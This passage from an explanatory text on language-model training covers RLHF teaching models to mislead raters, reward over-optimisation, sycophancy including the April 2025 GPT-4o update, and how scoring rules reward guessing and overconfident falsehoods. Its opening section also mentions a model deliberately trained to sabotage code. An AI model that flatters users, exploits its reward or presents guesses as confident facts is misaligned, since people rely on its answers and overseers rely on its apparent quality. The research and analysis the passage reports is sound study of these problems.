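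We don't know how large the effect is in commercial assistants. The models studied had 7 billion parameters and were trained with a single kind of reward, and raters judged their answers under time pressure. The programming reward was also deliberately narrow, whereas developers now train coding models on much more thorough tests. But giving raters more time isn't enough by itself, because the people whose judgements trained the first reading reward had no time limit.

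One response is to help raters find faults. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the source of those judgements, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same reading collection. People who could not read the passage picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Models can also write critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reviewers preferred a model's criticism of faulty code to a human's in 63 per cent of cases. The critic sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with the critic invented fewer than the critic did alone. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested such aids on errors that training has made persuasive, which are the errors raters most need help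 with.

They also tried to detect the misleading answers automatically from patterns of activity inside the model. The method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs written by a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it performed about as well as guessing on the models from ordinary RLHF.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model also makes errors, and training will exploit them even if the raters were right. The score it gives the language model's answers then keeps rising after their true quality has peaked, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

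The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each small one and scored the results with the large one. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in true quality followed

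gain = d × (a − b × d)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of 2. At a distance of 4 it is back to zero, and at 5 the answers are worse than those of the original model. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of *d* inside the bracket instead of *d*, so the decline was more gradual.

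Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't raise it and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. These results come from 2022 models, but they explain why developers still check a model against fresh judgements during training rather than relying on the reward score.

That precaution assumes the fresh judgements are sound. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the large reward model was right by definition, and its scores showed the decline. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, human judges approved more and more answers while correctness stayed flat, so a developer who monitored human approval would have seen only improvement.

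### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of raters rewarding the wrong thing. It includes accepting a false premise, confirming a mistaken calculation and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Some researchers also count flattery and excessive emotional support, even when there is no factual error. Shapira and colleagues restrict the term to agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which makes sycophancy possible to measure. They cite studies that found it in medicine, politics and mathematical proof, and in leading models as late as 2025. Sycophancy often increases after preference training and, in several studies, with model size.

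Their explanation starts from the rule that training multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(βr), where a larger β means stronger optimisation. For a given prompt, the change in how often the model agrees with a false belief is

change = Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the model's answers before preference training. A positive covariance means that training increases agreement.

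Suppose a user wrongly writes that Quennell was born in Leeds, and the model agrees 30 per cent of the time before preference training. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher than every correcting one. At β = 2, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e^1, or 2.72, raising it from 0.30 to 0.82, while the weight of the correcting answers stays at 0.70. Agreement rises to 0.82 out of 1.52, or about 54 per cent. At β = 4, the multiplier is 7.39 and agreement reaches about 76 per cent.

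If the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward at β = 2 would raise this to 2.7 per cent. The increase is small because the covariance contains the product of the shares of answers that agree and disagree with the user, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 when the model starts at 30 per cent agreement and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 when it starts at 1 per cent. If a model reliably gives Isaac Newton's correct birthplace whatever the user believes, training will do little to make it agree with a user who is wrong. Training can increase agreement more on obscure subjects such as Quennell, where the user is also least likely to notice a mistake.

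Average reward reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth, which are unusually charming, score 4. The agreeing answers average only 0.4, so weak optimisation reduces agreement, from 30 to 28 per cent at β = 0.25. But the exponential heavily weights the rare high scores as β grows, so agreement rises to 50 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 2. A developer who compared average scores, or tested the model only after light training, would wrongly expect stronger optimisation to reduce agreement.

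### From the raters to the reward

Optimisation amplifies bias that is already in the reward. A program that checks answers against known solutions rewards false agreement only if someone wrote the check incorrectly, but when the reward is based on preferences, the bias comes from the raters.

The reward model can learn to favour agreeing or correcting answers only from comparisons between the two. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, agreeing answers receive the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of a rater picking the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive. The gap of 0.5 in the Leeds example corresponds to 62 raters in 100 preferring the agreeing answer, so a modest bias is enough to produce it.

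Winning most comparisons is not always enough, because the average also depends on how decisive the wins and losses are. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative and light training would reduce agreement. A few comparisons in which nearly every rater recognises the error can therefore outweigh many in which a small majority prefers the wrong answer.

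Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might be biased. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues, whom they cite, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. Alternatively, raters may share the user's misconception and choose the answer they think is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if this is a large part of the problem, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

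Researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly higher for the challenges and similar across reward models.

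So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. With best-of-N sampling, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Across all the prompts, a version trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version it came from. One weakness is that the researchers produced the 128 answers by instructing the model to agree or correct, while the theory is about the answers a model gives without such instructions.

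### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βr) for agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) for correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the Leeds example at β = 2, the penalty is 0.5, exactly the advantage that the agreeing answers had, and agreement stays at 30 per cent. Among all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary preference training, so it disturbs the other effects of that training as little as possible.

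The penalty doesn't cure existing sycophancy, so a model that began by agreeing 30 per cent of the time still does. It also requires someone to identify the prompts that contain false beliefs, which for a subject like Quennell means already knowing the answer. Penalising agreement on every prompt would avoid this but would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. A program must also detect agreement, which is often implicit or a matter of emphasis. If the detector is imperfect, training against it teaches the model to exploit the detector's errors.

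Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still an open question whether a minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar case occurred in a commercial product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

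In the first account, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory of past conversations. The update had also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects.

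Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons carry the risk that Shapira and colleagues warn about, because the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt. A user who wrongly believes that Quennell came from Leeds, and is told he is right, has good reason to click thumbs up.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test results and the users' reactions, and released the update. The trial was poorly suited to reveal what was wrong with the new reward, because both relied on users' immediate approval.

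Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a quick patch, but removing the trained behaviour required different weights. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to its testers' impressions.

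### Can better preferences remove the fault?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that reforms of this kind cannot eliminate sycophancy as long as training relies on preferences, no matter how much data is collected. Whether one answer is better than another depends on accuracy, tone, detail and the user's needs, and a single choice between two answers records little of this. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that these choices still reflect, so the reward model learns it. Cheng argues that statements of what is wrong with an answer work better because each can be checked separately and together they narrow down what the model may say. He therefore recommends that developers collect what people reject rather than what they prefer.

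Cheng is right that more data alone won't help. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data, and the raters' bias still passes into the reward undiminished. But the same mathematics contradicts the stronger claim that preferences as such are at fault. If 62 raters in 100 chose the correcting answer in the Leeds example instead of the agreeing one, training at β = 2 would lower agreement from 30 to about 14 per cent. In the experiments, reward models trained on preferences already favoured correction on most prompts. The outcome depends on who the raters are and which pairs of answers they see. Raters who know the answer and did not write the prompt should help, as should more comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

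Asking raters to identify errors doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because a rater who cannot tell that Hull is wrong will not list it as an error. Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether a text contained factual errors, and assertive wording still misled them. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge whether answers were correct, rather than which they preferred, and RLHF made those judgments less accurate.

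As evidence, Cheng cites a study in which penalising wrong answers alone worked as well as standard reinforcement learning on mathematics. That study used an answer key to identify wrong answers, so the reliable check may explain the result more than the penalties do. The effect of a penalty also depends on what the model would say instead. Suppose the correct answer is Whitby, but a model names Hull 60 per cent of the time, Leeds 20, York 16 and Whitby 4. Ruling out Hull and rescaling the rest gives Leeds 50 per cent, York 40 and Whitby 10. Whitby becomes the most likely answer only after someone has ruled out Leeds and York too.

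Prohibitions can also conflict with each other more than Cheng assumes. A rule against unsupported claims conflicts with a rule against refusing reasonable questions whenever a user asks about someone like Quennell and the model has no source. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and proposes keeping preferences for those while using constraints for accuracy, logic and safety. The final training stage of Olmo 3 similarly divides the work between programs and a judge model.

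## Why do trained models still state falsehoods with confidence?

Better raters would not remove every confident error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls. The changing answers suggest that the model had no real information about the date, yet it answered every time. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes such errors likely and that standard tests then reward guessing.

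### Facts that seldom appear in the training text

A model can learn spelling from patterns because the same rules apply to thousands of words, but it cannot work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. It can give the date reliably only if its training text contained it.

Kalai and colleagues work out the consequences by comparing the writing of statements with the sorting of true ones from false ones. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are true and come from the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can sort this mixture. One accepts every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability and rejects the rest. A model that sorts badly must also write errors, at a rate of at least

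2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so V/E is about 0.005. If sorting valid answers from wrong ones fails 10 per cent of the time, the model's error rate when writing answers will be at least 20 per cent minus half a percentage point and δ.

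The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes statements that it considers probable and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering the probability of all those statements together would reduce the prediction penalty, training would already have made that change. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, since people seldom write that. An error-free base model is therefore possible in principle, but pretraining tends not to produce one.

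How often will a model face a question whose answer it has never seen? Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many more the text has missed. For facts without a pattern, the error rate is, with 99 per cent probability, at least

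s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears only once. With 100 million examples about birthdays and s at 20 per cent, the model will err at least 18 per cent of the time, less δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.9 and the bound is useless. The once-only facts need not be the ones the model gets wrong. A model with a perfect memory would recall those and still fail on the people it had never read about. If one of the two web pages about Quennell copies the other and the filters keep only one, his birthplace becomes a once-only fact.

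Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Base models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, although post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

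*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true, while a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to cause more errors in the model's output, which is plausible, but the formula doesn't show how many more. The theorem explains why errors would occur even with perfect data, but it is a poor guide to how often a particular assistant will make them.

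It also covers only base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise distinguishes accuracy, which will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, from hallucination, which a model can avoid by abstaining.

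### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most tests give no credit for doing so. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that Quennell was born in Whitby. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering has an expected score of 0.6, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, even when the model picks a birthday at random and has one chance in 365 of being right.

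Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score of answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. It breaks even when its confidence *p* satisfies *p* = 3 × (1 − *p*), which gives 75 per cent. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

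The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. The invented model gave 40 right and 60 wrong answers before its developers trained it to decline when unsure, and 35 right and 15 wrong afterward. Without a penalty, the earlier version scores 40 and the later version 35. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, they score −20 and 20. With a penalty of 3, they score −140 and −10, and a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

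Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These include MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

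Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to state a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold in their instructions, as some university entrance examinations in India have done. A model given the threshold can adapt to it. If the penalty is unstated, its size determines whether the test favours models that often abstain or models that often guess. They doubt that separate tests for hallucination will help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

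The argument shows what a test-taker should do under a given scoring rule, but not how strongly test scores shape the models. The 2025 paper contains no experiment that trains models under different rules. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026. Scoring influences models most directly in training on checked answers, where the reward is itself a score of 1 or 0. Elsewhere, its influence depends on how much weight developers give to test results when they choose which version to release. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that this weight can be considerable.

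### Confidence before and after post-training

If pretraining favours calibration, base models should be fairly well calibrated, and later training could make them less so. The best-known evidence is a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched clearly less well. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the chart covers only questions with four options.

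In *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues report a similar change in newer but much smaller models. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion weights with the versions that their makers had trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and counted an answer as confident if that mean was at least 0.95. A user reading the answer can't see this kind of confidence.

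The table gives each figure before and after post-training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so 0.26 means a gap of 26 percentage points. The third column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
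| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9 → 24.8 | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6 → 25.6 | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6 → 10.7 | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2 → 10.5 | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7 → 23.5 | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident wrong answers rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training, partly because the trained models were confident more often, including when they were right. The third column accounts for this. Answers held with at least 95 per cent confidence should be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time. All five base models met that standard, but after post-training between a tenth and a quarter of such answers were wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6 per cent were real falsehoods.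 On PopQA, confident errors were most common for moderately to very obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

The preprint's results are inconsistent in several places, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. Confident errors increase in every version of the results, but for Qwen3-8B the increase is 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. It is unclear whether the models also became less accurate. Accuracy falls in the main comparison but rises in a breakdown by question set, where Mistral-7B goes from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on TriviaQA.

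Chat formatting could be responsible for the confident errors, since an instruction-trained model normally receives each question between special markers. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave three trained models a bare question followed by "A:". Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, whose base model made 63; from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B, whose base model made 18; and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B, whose base model made 92. Without the formatting, the trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base models, although the paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0.

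Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. However, removing the formatting eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B, which suggests that formatting accounts for most of it in the latter two models. The comparison is imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none. The weights clearly matter, but so does the format in which people normally use these models.

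Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a copy after every training stage, shows when confident errors increase. The base model made 63. The count rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after training on checked answers. Errors also rose as a share of all confident answers, from about 4 per cent in the base model to about 8, 12 and 13 per cent after the three later stages. The rise in the last stage fits the argument about right-or-wrong scoring, but most of the increase occurred before any such reward was used.

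For the preference stage, Huang and colleagues blame both raters' liking for assertive answers and the form of the DPO objective. The penalty for a pair of answers falls as the gap between their implied rewards widens, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. If a pair concerns a person the model knows nothing about, this can teach the model to commit more strongly to one answer, even though it cannot in general learn which is true.

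Their remedy caps the gap, with a lower cap for prompts on which the starting model was unsure. After eight passes through the same 3,000 pairs, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35 per cent. After a single pass, the reduction was 2.4 per cent in this model and at most about 11 per cent in the others. The cap mostly prevents harm from prolonged training and does little about existing overconfidence.

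Asking the same question again doesn't reliably expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question, 68.4 per cent of the confident errors came back unchanged. A method that tries to tell right answers from wrong ones by looking for disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in trained ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

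Defensive prompts, which tell a model to reply "I do not know" unless it is completely confident, helped little in the main test. Confident errors in LLaMA-3-8B fell from 324 to 306, or 5.6 per cent, while the model kept only 65.2 per cent of its right answers. In a fuller table of four models, confident errors fell by between 5.0 and 74.8 per cent. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the smallest reduction and kept nearly all its right answers, while Qwen3-8B had the largest and kept 65.2 per cent. The main test reports the same 65.2 per cent for LLaMA-3-8B, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. In these models, the prompt removed a large share of confident errors only when it also removed many right answers.

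### Training that rewards abstention

A developer can change the reward instead of the prompt. Training on checked answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a false answer. Suppose a model answers the question about Quennell eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The group's average reward is 0.25. The wrong answers and the "I don't know" each fall 0.25 below that average, so training makes "I don't know" less likely.

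The alternative reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind and reports fewer hallucinations than training with a right-or-wrong reward. Under this reward, the same eight attempts average −0.375. Relative to that average, a right answer scores +1.375, abstaining scores +0.375 and a wrong answer scores −0.625. Training therefore favours the right answer most, but also favours abstaining over stating a falsehood.

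The effect depends on how often the model's answers are right. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the average score is −0.875, so abstaining scores 0.875 above the average and each wrong answer 0.125 below it. A right-or-wrong reward would have taught the model nothing here, since all eight attempts would have scored zero. If six attempts are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.625, so abstaining scores 0.625 below it. The model learns to answer questions about Newton and to decline questions about people it can't identify. The dividing line is an average of zero, where right and wrong answers are equally common. This is the 50 per cent threshold from the scoring example, and a penalty of 3 for wrong answers would move it to 75 per cent.

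This works only under two conditions. The model must sometimes abstain before training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. Example answers of "I don't know" can provide a starting point. The model also needs an internal signal of whether its answer is likely to be right, or the training won't carry over to questions outside the training set. Huang and colleagues found such a signal in Mistral-7B. A simple classifier using activity in the middle layers distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.81 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing.

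A model that abstains always gives up some right answers. If it is well calibrated and declines whenever its confidence is 40 per cent, it loses 40 right answers for every 60 wrong ones it avoids. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 50 per cent, it avoids at least one error for each right answer it gives up. With a threshold of 75 per cent, it may give up nearly three right answers to avoid one error, since an answer just below the threshold is right almost three times in four. That trade makes more sense for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz. If nearly all the training questions are too hard for the model, abstaining is nearly always the better choice during training, and the model may start to decline easy questions too.

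Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence along with its answer, so that it can still give answers it is unsure of. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that score and the stated confidence. Whatever the model's true accuracy, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence matches that accuracy. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60 per cent confidence, but only 0.24 if it states 95 per cent. The user still has to decide what to do with an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right.

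### Hallucination rates in current models

The leading models are much larger than those in the experiments above. Outside tests can measure how often these models state falsehoods instead of declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1. Declining doesn't change the score, so a model that declines every question scores 0.

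The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. It measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining or answering only in part. The table shows four invented models, each asked 1,000 questions, that give no partial answers.

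| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate (%) | Share of its answers that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 405 | 35 | 92 | 42 |
| B | 600 | 204 | 196 | 51 | 25 |
| C | 900 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| D | 100 | 300 | 600 | 33 | 75 |

Model C has a much higher hallucination rate than model D, yet its answers are far more likely to be correct. C answers most questions correctly and guesses at nearly all the rest. D often declines to answer, but is usually wrong when it does.

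Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent while accuracy rose by 4 points. Models A and B in the table have these hallucination rates and the same difference in accuracy, but their accuracy levels are invented. In that example, false answers fall by half with no loss of right ones. The improvement therefore did not come from caution alone, but the test can't show which change in training produced it.

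In October 2026 the company released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate on this version, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent. In April, the lowest rate on the original questions was 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the revised version, answering 68 per cent of the questions correctly. Argon is not among the top three on the main score, so it has at most the 46 points of third place. Given its 4 per cent hallucination rate, it therefore answers at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

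In the published scores, Carbon leads the main ranking with 54 points and Fable is third with 46. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and declines or only partly answers 37. Fable gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or only partly answers 10, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Fable gives nine more right answers than Carbon but also 17 more false ones. It would be more useful only to someone for whom a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

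## Can a model learn new facts after pretraining?

Rewarding abstention can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked where Halvard Quennell was born, but it can't teach the model that he was born in Whitby. Adding that fact to the example answers for SFT works to some extent, but it can make the model less accurate about other people.

An example answer teaches a model facts as well as a way of responding. Suppose a contractor writes "Halvard Quennell was born in Whitby, where he learned to grind lenses." The answer shows the model how to respond, with a full sentence, a definite place and an extra detail, but it also makes two factual claims. If the base model gives "Whitby" a probability of 4 per cent at that point, the penalty is −log 0.04, or about 3.2. Training can change the weights to reduce this penalty by linking Quennell with Whitby, or by making definite place names more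 probable after "was born in", whoever the sentence is about. When the model is asked about another obscure person, only the second change affects the answer, and it produces a plausible guess. If the base model had already linked Quennell with Whitby, the penalty would have been small and the example would mostly have taught the form of the answer.

### Training on unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The researchers first sorted thousands of factual questions by how well the base model knew the answers. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the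 most probable answer was right in all ten prompts. By this measure, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown, 24 per cent were highly known, and the remaining 40 per cent fell in between.

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned most of the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

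accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are known and half unknown, accuracy is about 40.6 per cent when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. It drops to 36.4 per cent once the model has learned the unknown ones too.

Training on unknown facts damaged even secure knowledge. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point, but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data. For a version trained only on highly known facts, the figures were 98.7 and 98.4 per cent, so long training alone didn't cause the drop. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of the damage, but either way the model didn't learn the new facts. The most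 useful examples were facts that the model got right in some prompts and wrong in others. Training on those alone gave an overall accuracy of 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for training on highly known facts alone.

### How new facts disturb old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the smallest model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by 15 points as it learned the new ones. This drop did not occur when the training set contained no unknown facts.

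Learning new facts might make a model less accurate on old ones because it learns to guess, because it runs out of room, or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. Guessing or a lack of room should have caused similar losses in both cases, so interference is the better explanation.

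Their account treats the model's knowledge as a single store. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training links the key to an answer. Similar subjects have overlapping keys, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap. If enough of these increases add up, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

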